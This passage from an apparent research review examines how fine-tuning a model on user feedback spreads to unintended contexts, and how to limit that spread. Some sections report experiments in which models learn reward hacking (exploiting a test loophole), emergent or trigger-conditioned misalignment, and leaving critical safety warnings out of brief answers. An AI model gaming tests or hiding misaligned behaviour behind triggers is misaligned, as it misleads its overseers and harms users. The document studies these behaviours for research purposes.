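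The points here are repeated trainings of one behavior, so they show more directly than the C3PO study did that a behavior spreads further as a model learns it better. In that study's plot of adherence against out-of-scope change, the points presumably represented different pieces of feedback.

The usual ways of restraining training didn't help much. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither changed the slope for any domain by more than 0.13. Stronger restraint mostly moved models down the same line. If the Jared feedback works this way, increasing weight decay will protect the landlord's emails mainly by making Jared's longer again.

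The toy model gives a possible reason. Training moves the shared weight a and the Jared-only weight b equally, so the landlord's log-odds always rise half as much as Jared's. Plotting the landlord's rise against Jared's therefore gives a line with a slope of one half on the log-odds scale, which is similar to the probit scale. A penalty on the size of the changes shrinks both equally, so it doesn't change the slope.

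Such a penalty even favors spillover. Raising Jared's log-odds by 1 takes a total squared weight change of 1 if only b changes, but 0.5 if both weights change equally. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result by Soligo and colleagues that real networks need smaller weight changes to become misaligned in general than in one domain only.

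### Training only the later layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from the input to the predicted next word. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighboring layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all 10 domain pairs. From medicine to home repair, for example, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three.

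Because the lines also have different intercepts, the researchers compared pairs of models whose rates in the training domain were within two points of each other. Training the last layers lowered the rate of unsafe advice in other domains by a median of 2 points across all pairs, but by 28 points among pairs that gave such advice at least half the time in the training domain. As in the invented example, the benefit depends on how well the model has learned the behavior.

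The models were about as sycophantic outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers the researchers trained. Nobody seems to have tested whether a preference for short answers behaves the same way, but it might well, since it can apply to almost any prompt, whereas unsafe advice has to take a different form in each domain.

Restricting training to later layers could also block generalization that the user wants. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the later layers again gave shallower slopes, meaning that a given improvement on the original test came with less improvement on tests with other kinds of text or other languages. Similarly, a model might learn to shorten the emails in its training data but do less well on new emails to Jared.

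It is still unclear why depth matters. The researchers also pushed a model toward unsafe answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, without changing its weights. This worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layers where a behavior is easiest to provoke don't seem to determine how far training spreads it.

### Contexts that resemble the default

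Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, varied the system prompt instead of the subject. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors under 15 system prompts each, which made 120 models, and tested every model under the other prompts too. The behaviors were:

- mentioning goblins, a quirk that had spread through OpenAI's models;
- reasoning concisely about math problems;
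- confirming a user's answer to a math problem with praise;
- reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

Concise reasoning is closest to the Jared feedback. Its training data consisted of correct solutions that Qwen wrote when told to use fewer than 100 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when there is no system prompt, and that this persona also influences its behavior under every other prompt. The closer the persona produced by the training prompt is to this default, the more training changes the part shared across prompts, and the more the behavior spreads to them. In the toy model, this means the trained behavior depends more on weight a when the training context is closer to the default.

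Before any training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt was from the default of no system prompt. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token, and compared the result with the default's average. They measured how narrowly a behavior generalized as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. Behaviors stayed narrower when the training prompt was further from the default, with a mean correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These correlations leave a lot unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using the distance only to rank contexts, not to forecast how far a behavior will spread.

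A correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance directly. Before teaching a model the behavior, they trained it to respond to web text under a given system prompt as it would with no system prompt. The behavior then spread more widely in all nine combinations they tried. With a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor, the gap in reward hacking between the training prompt and the others fell from 18.5 points to zero. A control that aligned two unrelated prompts with each other hardly changed the distance, and the gap rose to 26 points. But for sycophancy, the same control narrowed the gap from 26 to 17 points, so extra training of any kind may account for some of the effect.

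Evidence from the model's activations fits the idea. Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained model's activations at selected positions with the untrained model's. When a behavior had stayed narrow, replacing activations in the system prompt removed more of it. When a behavior had spread, replacing activations at the marker that opens the assistant's answer had more effect. This marker is the same in every context.

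People usually talk to an assistant in or near its default context, so the hypothesis predicts that feedback like Jared's will spread widely unless something limits it. It also suggests that if a model is trained on a user's corrections one after another, the second might overgeneralize more than the first. After a model learned to mention goblins in the default context, sycophancy it later learned under other prompts spread more, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Training separate LoRA weights for each correction from the same base model, as the C3PO study did, would avoid this problem.

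A user may also be unable to undo the spread with another instruction. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse them. The trained model still accepted 26% of them, while the untrained model accepted none.

### Preserving behavior in the default context

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy close to C3PO's preservation terms. They trained the behavior under one system prompt while penalizing the KL divergence between the base and trained models when neither had a system prompt. In another version, they replaced the penalty with replay, sampling the base model's answers without a system prompt and mixing them into the training data.

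The training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant," and behaviors trained with it normally spread widely to other prompts. Each cell below gives the behavior's rate under the training prompt, followed by its average rate under other prompts.

| Behavior and model | No constraint | KL under the default prompt | Replayed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% | 62.7% / 4.0% |
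| Goblins, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% | 64.7% / 5.4% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-4B | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
| Reward hacking, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

Both versions sharply reduced the spread without weakening the trained behavior. Preserving answers in one context also protected many contexts that were not in the training data. This is encouraging evidence that an email to a dentist might stay the same even if the preservation set included only the landlord's emails. However, the protection was far from complete for reward hacking, and the table doesn't cover concise reasoning.

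The condition can be as small as a random code in the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to give risky financial advice when the code was present, then asked it general questions. Without the penalty, it gave misaligned answers to 61% of them with the code and 49% under other prompts. With the penalty, the figures were 61% and 5%. Jared's name is a similarly small cue, but the right answer also depends on whether the prompt asks for an email. Zhao and colleagues used only fixed system prompts and left open whether their findings extend to contexts that a model has to infer from the conversation.

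They also tried the penalty with reinforcement learning, where the model discovers behaviors by trial and error. Their coding task had a loophole that let the model define its own passing test. Ordinary training raised the share of correct solutions from 38% to 45%, but the model exploited the loophole in 50% of its answers. With a KL penalty in the default context, the model solved 44% of the problems and almost never used the loophole, even under the training prompt.

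That was the desired outcome for cheating, but it would be a failure for feedback, because preserving behavior elsewhere also removed the new behavior from the context where it was wanted. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from finding the loophole often enough to learn it. C3PO shows the model the wanted answer directly, so its results should be closer to those of the experiments with demonstrations.

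### Why some constraints fail and others work

Mukherjee and colleagues found that regularization hardly changed how far a behavior spread, whereas Zhao and colleagues nearly stopped the spread by adding a single preservation term. This is probably because weight decay and LoRA rank limit changes to the weights without distinguishing between prompts, while the preservation term applies specifically to prompts where the answers should stay the same. In the toy model, it keeps a fixed and lets b change.

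Kaczér and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice and insecure code, and calculated the KL penalty on the same prompts that taught the bad behavior. On the legal dataset, the penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 25% to 2%, but it also reduced bad answers to legal questions from 23% to 9%. Adding 5% ordinary examples from other subjects worked almost as well on general questions and left the rate of bad answers to legal questions at 21%.

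The KL penalty was even more restrictive when the task contradicted what the model already knew. On algebra problems where the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, models trained with the penalty scored 0% or 1%, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38%. Zhao and colleagues found a milder effect in reinforcement learning. A KL penalty on the training prompts stopped the cheating but raised accuracy only to 41%, compared with 44% when a penalty of the same size was applied in the default context. With three runs each, that difference could be noise.

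| Constraint | Where it applies | Trained behavior | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay or LoRA rank (Mukherjee and colleagues) | All trained weights | Weaker under strong restraint | Falls mainly when the trained behavior does |
| Training only the last layers (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Three layers | Can stay strong | Lower for unsafe advice, unchanged for sycophancy |
| KL on the training prompts (Kaczér and colleagues) | Where behavior should change | Down 31% to 62% | Down about 90% |
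| 5% ordinary examples (Kaczér and colleagues) | Unrelated prompts | About the same | Down 78% to 95% |
| KL or replay under the default prompt (Zhao and colleagues) | One other context | About the same or stronger | Down 71% to 90% |

The rows come from different models and behaviors, so small differences between them mean little. Each number from Kaczér and colleagues also comes from a single run.

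Another possible explanation is that Mukherjee and colleagues changed the subject of the questions, while Zhao and colleagues changed the system prompt, which a model may more easily treat as a separate context. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could repeat the medical-advice experiment with preserved answers about cooking and measure unsafe advice about home repair, a subject in neither set. If the choice of prompts is what matters, the slope for home repair should become shallower with the cooking answers but stay about the same with more weight decay.

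The choice of preserved examples also matters. Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by selecting ordinary examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. On the legal dataset, this lowered general misalignment to 0.8%, from 2.3% with a random selection. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that examples in which the model describes itself limited the spread better than ordinary examples making up 1% to 33% of the data.

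C3PO could borrow the selection idea. A developer could first train on the Jared pairs without any preservation terms, find the near-scope prompts where the answers changed most, and put those prompts in the preservation set for the real training run. This would focus the constraint on prompts where spillover occurs, instead of where GPT-4 predicts it.

### Why KL preservation hurt adherence in the C3PO study

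Replacing the stored answers with a KL penalty reduced adherence in the C3PO study, but the two methods worked about equally well in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The direction of the KL divergence can't explain this difference, because the penalty in both studies discouraged the trained model from giving a low probability to what the base model would have written.

Stephan and colleagues may have used too strong a penalty. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 was enough to suppress nearly all the cheating, and that raising it mainly reduced accuracy.

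The prompts might also be responsible, because C3PO's near-scope prompts closely resemble the prompts where behavior should change. Holding every next-word probability fixed in an email to a dentist may make it hard to change how the network writes an email to Jared, while training on one stored answer per prompt restricts the network less. Zhao and colleagues preserved behavior under a different system prompt, which probably conflicted less with the behavior they were teaching.

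A third possibility is the training method. DPO's gradient shrinks as training goes on, so a strict penalty could halt the change early. Zhao and colleagues compared KL and replay using SFT, whose gradient may stay strong for longer.

Researchers could start by rerunning C3PO with a range of KL weights. If one weight matched the stored answers on both adherence and out-of-scope change, the strength of the penalty would be the simplest explanation. If none did, they could apply the penalty only to the out-of-scope prompts and keep stored answers for the near-scope ones. If adherence then recovered, that would suggest the resemblance between prompts was the cause. Replacing DPO with SFT on the same data would test the effect of the training method.

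### Spread that ordinary tests miss

Low average spread can hide a problem on particular prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as one about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

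Ordinary data from an unrelated source left a larger gap between behavior inside and outside the trained context. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat. Even when code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Reducing the code to 20% of the mixture lowered that second rate only to 22%. In a separate test, they trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless examples, and code-related cues could still bring back misaligned behavior.

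The harmless recipes resemble C3PO's near-scope prompts because they share everything with the harmful ones except the fish. But the model could still associate fish with harm outside recipes. Similarly, a preservation set of only emails to other people would not keep the trained behavior out of a birthday toast to Jared.

The same caution applies to the 4% average that Zhao and colleagues report for goblins. One of the other prompts was "You are a tool-using AI assistant," which is much closer to the training prompt than one about a noir detective. The rate under the closest prompts would be more informative than the average.

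Superficial differences in the data can also make a remedy look better than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Length is hard to control for when the feedback is about brevity, because the trained and preserved answers differ in length by design. Feedback about tone, with lengths matched, would better test whether preservation depends on the context.

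Training can also bring out a behavior that no one thought to measure. In *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to explain science like a rubber duck also discouraged friendships, because documents from an earlier stage of training described a character who did both.

Inoculation prompting, a popular defense against emergent misalignment, doesn't suit verbal feedback. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove it when people use the model. The model tends to associate the behavior with the instruction and shows less of the behavior without it. In Jared's case, this would make short emails depend on having the feedback sentence in the prompt, but the purpose of training was to make that sentence unnecessary.

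### Putting a gate in front of the change

A gate controls whether each request uses the changed model, so the change does not have to be confined within shared weights. SERAC, a model editor from 2022, works this way. Mitchell and colleagues trained its classifier on pairs of an edit and an input, labeled according to whether the edit applied. SERAC uses the changed model if the classifier gives any stored edit a probability of at least 0.5 of applying to the request.

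The same design could work with C3PO's LoRA weights. The system would add the weights for the Jared feedback only when the gate classified a request as an email to Jared. Every other request would go to the base model, so there would be no spillover as long as the gate was right. Training could then put more weight on the in-scope pairs, with less concern for the effect on the landlord example. C3PO's prompts are already labeled as in-scope or near-scope, so they could be used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on many pieces of feedback might work on new ones without further training.

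However, a gate that opens by mistake applies the whole change, whereas a preservation term that is slightly too weak might shorten the landlord's email by only a sentence. Mistaken openings can also be common relative to correct ones when the relevant requests are rare. If one request in fifty is an email to Jared, and the gate stays closed for 99% of the others, about what SERAC's classifier achieved on easy inputs, it would still open by mistake about once for every two emails to Jared. A current language model should make a much better gate than a small classifier from 2022, but it would add a step to every request.

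SERAC's usual classifier can also misjudge near-scope prompts because it converts the edit and the input into separate lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. An email to a boss and an email to a landlord can end up close together, even though the feedback applies only to certain recipients. Mitchell and colleagues also tested a slower classifier that processes the edit and the input together, which makes such details easier to compare.

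SERAC applies only the most relevant edit to each request, which limits interference between edits. But a user might want emails to Jared to be concise and all work emails to end with a first name. Both corrections apply to a budget-review email to Jared, so a gate for verbal feedback would have to select several corrections at once, and their combined LoRA weights would have to work together. The C3PO study has tested such combinations only for pairs of corrections.

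## Benchmarks of models that keep the feedback in the prompt

A strong enough model could decide when feedback applies without a separate classifier. It could read "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared" at the top of every conversation, notice that the current request is about a landlord, and ignore the feedback. If models did this reliably, nobody would need synthetic preference data or preservation terms.

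### The case for leaving the weights alone

Keeping feedback in the prompt doesn't permanently change the model, so the user can undo a mistake by deleting a line. The user can also replace Jared's name with a new boss's, and can reuse the same line when the provider releases a new model, whereas LoRA weights fit only the model they modify.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on simulated users with a month of activity across several apps. Putting a user's whole history in the prompt took about 410,000 tokens per request, while a summary that the model kept up to date took about 3,000 to 5,000. With the summary instead of the full history, overall accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.4% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 47.7% to 51.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

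Feedback kept in the prompt can be deleted, but this helps only if someone deletes it. Some preferences in this benchmark expire, such as an interest in cruises while planning a trip. GPT-5.5 still relied on the expired preference in 26% of cases when it used its own summary, and in 51% when it used Mem0, a commercial memory product.

The benchmarks below test the harder question of whether models apply stored feedback only where it belongs. Unlike the feedback in the C3PO study, most of their preferences don't state a domain. A typical one is that the user likes a humorous tone, and the model has to work out when humor is appropriate. These preferences are closer to the reply of the user who just says "too long", and current models would probably do better with feedback that states its domain, like the full Jared sentence.

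### Jokes in a letter to the tax office

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write formal messages on behalf of users with stored preferences. It has 10 invented users and 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent. Each user has about 150 stored facts and five preferences about things like tone, format, emojis and nicknames. A preference for bold text might suit a letter to the tax office, but a preference for a comedian's perspective would not.

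Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. A model judge then checked whether each preference showed up in the message. This gives two rates:

- The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied anyway.
- The appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that it applied.

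| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

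Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. Every model could list all the stored preferences when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences better also over-apply them more. Their table supports this only weakly. The correlation between the rate of applying suitable preferences and the rate of misapplying unsuitable ones is about 0.5, and it nearly disappears without Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of either kind. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro applied suitable preferences about equally often, but Gemini misapplied preferences more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. Better evidence comes from two models that the researchers ran with and without reasoning. Reasoning made both models follow general instructions better and raised both rates.

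Misapplication also depends heavily on the prompt. The default version included the instruction that the stored information "should be considered in how a response should be constructed." Adding two sentences with an instruction to apply only the appropriate preferences cut misapplication from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 53% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2 and from 61% to 41% for DeepSeek V3.2. Appropriate application fell by less than four percentage points for each model. Much of the failure in the table may come from models treating the default prompt as an instruction to use everything.

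This is a large improvement on 2024, when Mistral overapplied feedback despite a similar instruction. But each message has about three unsuitable preferences on average, so at a rate of 13%, even the improved Gemini would misapply about four preferences across ten messages.

### The same request in two situations

Newer models still struggle when they have to infer from the situation whether a preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user makes the same request and has the same stored preference in both, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user wants help choosing a drink at a market, and the stored preference is for single-origin coffee, always poured by hand. In one situation the user has plenty of credit, and in the other the user has only enough for the self-serve urn.

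Most models did fairly well when choosing from four ready-made replies. Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-based reply in the wrong situation only 11.5% of the time. When it wrote its own answers, it used the preference in both the right and the wrong situation in 88.7% of pairs. For the coffee drinker with little credit, it picked the house drip from the list, but its own answer began "Skip the urn" and suggested getting coffee at another shop later.

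The eight models used the preference in both written answers in 71% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92% (Grok 4.6) of pairs. Both answers were right in only 4% to 18% of pairs. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true but not apply, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 18% to 27%. This gain was much smaller than the one in BenchPreS, perhaps because the norms of a formal letter are easier to recognize than the implications of a nearly empty wristband.

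These scores may understate how well the models do, because Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered both options, such as a pour-over if the user can afford it and the drip coffee otherwise. Many users would be happy with such an answer. This removed 6% to 18% of each model's pairs.

The benchmark also shows why a simple filter on stored feedback wouldn't be enough. In 98.6% of pairs, the preference passed a check for relevance to the request in both situations. Similarly, a filter that retrieves feedback about emails would retrieve the Jared sentence for the landlord email.

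### How irrelevant preferences affect the wording

One explanation is that text in the prompt influences the answer even when it is irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RPEval, a benchmark in which the model should ignore a stored preference, use it to support the answer or let it dominate the answer. In one example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and the stored preferences contain words such as "reunion" and "lively". These words became more probable as the model wrote, and its suggestions shifted toward a party. Feng and colleagues call this tendency to reuse words and styles already in the prompt attraction bias. The word "concise" could similarly make a model's explanation of why the sky is blue a little shorter.

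Attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, support the same conclusion. In *OP-Bench* (2026), Hu, Long and colleagues found that models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The benchmark's 1,700 test items cover irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and repetition. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, with smaller drops for simple retrieval than for more elaborate memory systems. The test's design causes part of the drop, because a model without memories can't bring them up inappropriately.

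Models also made many mistakes on RPEval when they only had to classify the preference. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that should be ignored, while DeepSeek-V3 identified 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Feng and colleagues see a trend of more capable models being worse at ignoring preferences, but it holds only among the three larger models, since Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, did worst.

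The proposed remedy is to have the model consider what the user would have typed under each possible intention. For example, someone who wanted a party-themed gift for the cat would probably have mentioned the party. This raised accuracy on individual preferences from about 40% to 52%, still far below the human score of 93%. It also fixed about 80% of the failures from a deployed commercial assistant.

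### Knowing, deciding and writing

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tried to find the point at which models go wrong. They gave the cases from BenchPreS and RPEval to four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. In one condition, the model only labeled each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress". In another, it only answered the request. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for fulfillment (how fully it reflected the preferences that applied) and for leakage (how fully it reflected those that didn't).

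On BenchPreS, Google's Gemma-4-31B labeled 99% of the inapplicable preferences correctly. But when it wrote the messages, its leakage score was 9.44, higher than its fulfillment score of 8.23.

A model that keeps the feedback in its prompt could fail in three ways. Once it has to write, it might no longer recognize whether a preference applies (a knowledge failure). It might recognize this but make the wrong decision about following the preference (a decision failure), or make the right decision and then write something that doesn't match it (a generation failure).

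To test for a knowledge failure, Jang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct label from a model's internal activations. Probes trained on activations from labeling also worked on activations from answering. In the middle and later layers, they ranked an applicable preference above an inapplicable one 80% to 100% of the time, where chance is 50%. The activations therefore still contained this information when the model answered, but the model didn't necessarily use it. The probe's confidence poorly predicted whether the model behaved correctly.

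To separate the other two failures, the researchers had each model write its labels and then its answer in a single response. An answer that contradicted correct labels counted as a generation failure, and one that followed wrong labels counted as a decision failure. Decision failures were more common in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Ministral-3-8B, the smallest model, labeled 84% of BenchPreS's inapplicable preferences correctly when labeling was its only task, but 19% when it also had to answer.

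Raising the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from low to high didn't help. Its leakage score stayed at about 8.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems and found that they often recalled a preference but didn't act on it. It attributes most of these failures to a different cause, misunderstanding the preference. The two studies may be describing different problems, since a model can ignore relevant feedback for different reasons than it uses irrelevant feedback.

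### A shift toward applying everything

A model's labels could get worse because it can no longer tell the two kinds of preference apart, or because it has become readier to apply both. Jang and colleagues distinguished these with a score that they calculated just before the model wrote each label:

score = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score means that the model favors "Apply". If the model had become worse at telling applicable preferences from inapplicable ones, the two groups' scores would overlap more. If it had only become more likely to apply preferences in general, all the scores would rise together.

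The researchers used matched prompts that differed only in what the model had to do after labeling: nothing, write "Task completed.", or answer the user. They read the scores before the model began any second step.

The instruction to answer raised Gemma's average score on BenchPreS by about 5.2, while the fixed phrase lowered it by 0.5. The score is the logarithm of the odds of "Apply", so a rise of 5.2 multiplies those odds by about 175. If Gemma would have rejected a preference by 100 to 1, it would now accept it by nearly 2 to 1. The instruction raised the score in all 12 combinations, though the smallest rise multiplied the odds by only 1.35. In 11 of the 12, the change in the ability to rank applicable preferences above inapplicable ones was within the margin of noise.

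If all the scores rise by about the same amount, subtracting that amount should correct for it. Jang and colleagues estimated the average rise on a fifth of the cases, subtracted it from every score in the rest, and let the model label and answer as before. On BenchPreS, Ministral-3-8B then labeled 71% of inapplicable preferences correctly, up from 15%.

The effect on the answers could be much smaller. For the same model on RPEval, leakage fell only from 5.37 to 4.94, and for Gemma it didn't change. A single number can't correct a label when the model ranks the preferences in the wrong order. The number also has to be estimated separately for each model and dataset, which takes labeled examples and access to the model's probabilities. A provider could do this, but a user of a commercial assistant couldn't.

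### Deciding first, and deciding separately

A simpler option is to have the model label the preferences before it answers, either in the same response or in a separate call. The table shows fulfillment and then leakage on BenchPreS for both versions.

| Model | Answer only | Labels, then answer | Labels in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 7.05 / 9.33 | 7.44 / 8.62 | 8.31 / 2.71 |
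| Ministral-3-14B | 7.16 / 9.04 | 8.21 / 6.87 | 8.39 / 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.85 / 9.51 | 8.01 / 3.12 | 8.75 / 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.23 / 9.44 | 6.81 / 1.83 | 8.22 / 1.06 |

Deciding first which preferences applied cut Gemma's leakage to 1.83, but its fulfillment fell from 8.23 to 6.81. It had become too cautious, labeling only 64% of the applicable preferences "Apply", compared with 88% when labeling was its only task. The other three models showed no such drop in fulfillment.

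A separate call brought Gemma's fulfillment back to 8.22 and reduced leakage to 1.06, close to the lowest possible score of 1. This also suggests that attraction bias is weaker than it first appears. The preferences were apparently still in the prompt when Gemma wrote its answer, but they hardly affected the answer once the prompt included the right labels.

This is the strongest evidence that a user like Jared's employee may not need to train a model. One call could decide whether the feedback applies, and a second could answer, with the feedback in the prompt only if it does. Nobody seems to have tried this with a current model on C3PO's 100 pieces of feedback, which would be the most direct comparison with training.

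On RPEval, Gemma's leakage was still about 5 with a separate call, which is a reason for caution. The method depends on good labels, and Gemma had labeled only 74% of the inapplicable preferences correctly.

Jang's results also suggest that a model that over-applies feedback while answering might still label scope well enough, when asked separately, to build a training set, although the researchers don't draw this inference. The model could check each of C3PO's generated prompts and remove those that GPT-4 had put in the wrong set. At Gemma's error rate on BenchPreS, it would mislabel about 10 of the 960 near-scope prompts for a piece of feedback, compared with about 250 at Gemma's error rate on RPEval. The first figure would be excellent, but BenchPreS excludes every case on which the annotators disagreed, and those are the cases where checking a training set would help most. A stated domain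 should make labeling easier, so the number of errors for the Jared sentence may fall between the two figures.

### What a shorter answer leaves out

Following a preference for short answers can remove something the user needs, even when the preference applies. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models about 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The stored facts for the generator question mention an attached garage, so a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

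Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to a model's memory made every model leave out critical information more often. The share of answers with something critical missing rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Most of the loss occurred because the answers were shorter. Across several kinds of stored cue, answers were 14 points more likely to miss something critical, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. The loss isn't inevitable, though, since a 23-word answer from Gemini included a warning about distance from the house.

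As with the labels, splitting the work into two steps helped. In a harder version, the stored memory also described the user as anxious, and the user asked the model to keep it simple. The model first listed the points the user had to know, without seeing the stored preferences, and then wrote a short answer that included them. This reduced the share of answers with something missing from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek and from 68% to 44% for Gemini. Simply instructing DeepSeek not to leave out important information reduced its share to 31%.

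Training wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem, because C3PO doesn't check that a shortened response keeps the important information. If the judge scored only length, a three-line email to Jared would count as successful even if it left out the new date for the budget review.

### How reliable the model judges are

Nearly all these results depend on a model to judge the answers. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests such judges. Each of its 403 scenarios has a conversation history, a new request, one appropriate response and one with a deliberate error. The judge must classify a response as using the user's information properly, using too little of it, or using information that shouldn't apply. One type of error, scope leakage, is applying a preference outside an identifiable boundary, as would happen if the Jared rule were applied to the landlord.

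| Judge | Over-application recognized | Scope leakage recognized | Good responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.5% | 70.5% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% | 63.6% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.6% | 50.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.7% | 29.5% | 2.5% |

Judges also mistook one type of error for its opposite. In 27% of cases where a response had failed to use information that applied, they labeled it as having used information that didn't apply. A study that relied on such a judge could therefore count a long email to Jared as over-application. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly.

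Errors like these make differences between methods look smaller. Suppose a judge catches 70% of overgeneralized answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one method overgeneralizes in 50% of its answers and another in 10%, their measured rates will be 40% and 16%. The measured difference is 24 points instead of 40, although the methods are still ranked correctly. The ranking can change if one method's mistakes are harder to detect. A judge is more likely to miss the change when an email to the landlord loses one sentence than when it shrinks to a single line, so a method that causes many small changes could get too good a score.

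How much this matters depends on the judge's task. In BenchPreS, people decided which preferences applied, and the judge only had to check whether each one appeared in the message. It agreed with a human annotator 89% of the time. Jang's study also used existing labels for which preferences applied, so its judge had a similarly narrow task. PairPref's judge also had to assess whether each answer suited the situation, so PairPref's low success rates are less certain.

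Comparing two responses is also easier than judging each separately. Judges in PERSEVALBENCH gave the appropriate response a higher score in only 63% of pairs when they scored responses separately, but picked it in 89% when they saw both together. GPT-4 in the C3PO study and the people who checked BPS's reverse pairs also compared two responses, so they had the easier task. But GPT-4 chose the response that followed the feedback better, not the one that used it appropriately, so the 89% figure may not apply to its judgments.

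Human annotators are an imperfect standard too. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two annotators recognized 94% of the responses that used too little information, far more than any of these judges, but only 56% of those that used information they shouldn't have used. Kimi recognized 70% of the latter, but it also flagged 26% of the good responses, compared with about 6% for the annotators. Some of the deliberate errors may be too minor for a reader to mind. Others could be like the missing carbon monoxide warning, which a user has no way of noticing.

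## Observation of people and products

Researchers test for spillover with prompts where they already suspect it, such as the landlord email. In ordinary use, nobody chooses prompts to test for it, so people may notice a change long before anyone knows its cause. This happened when ChatGPT started mentioning goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes how the company investigated its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI found the source only after GPT-5.4, when the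 words became even more common.

### A reward for one personality

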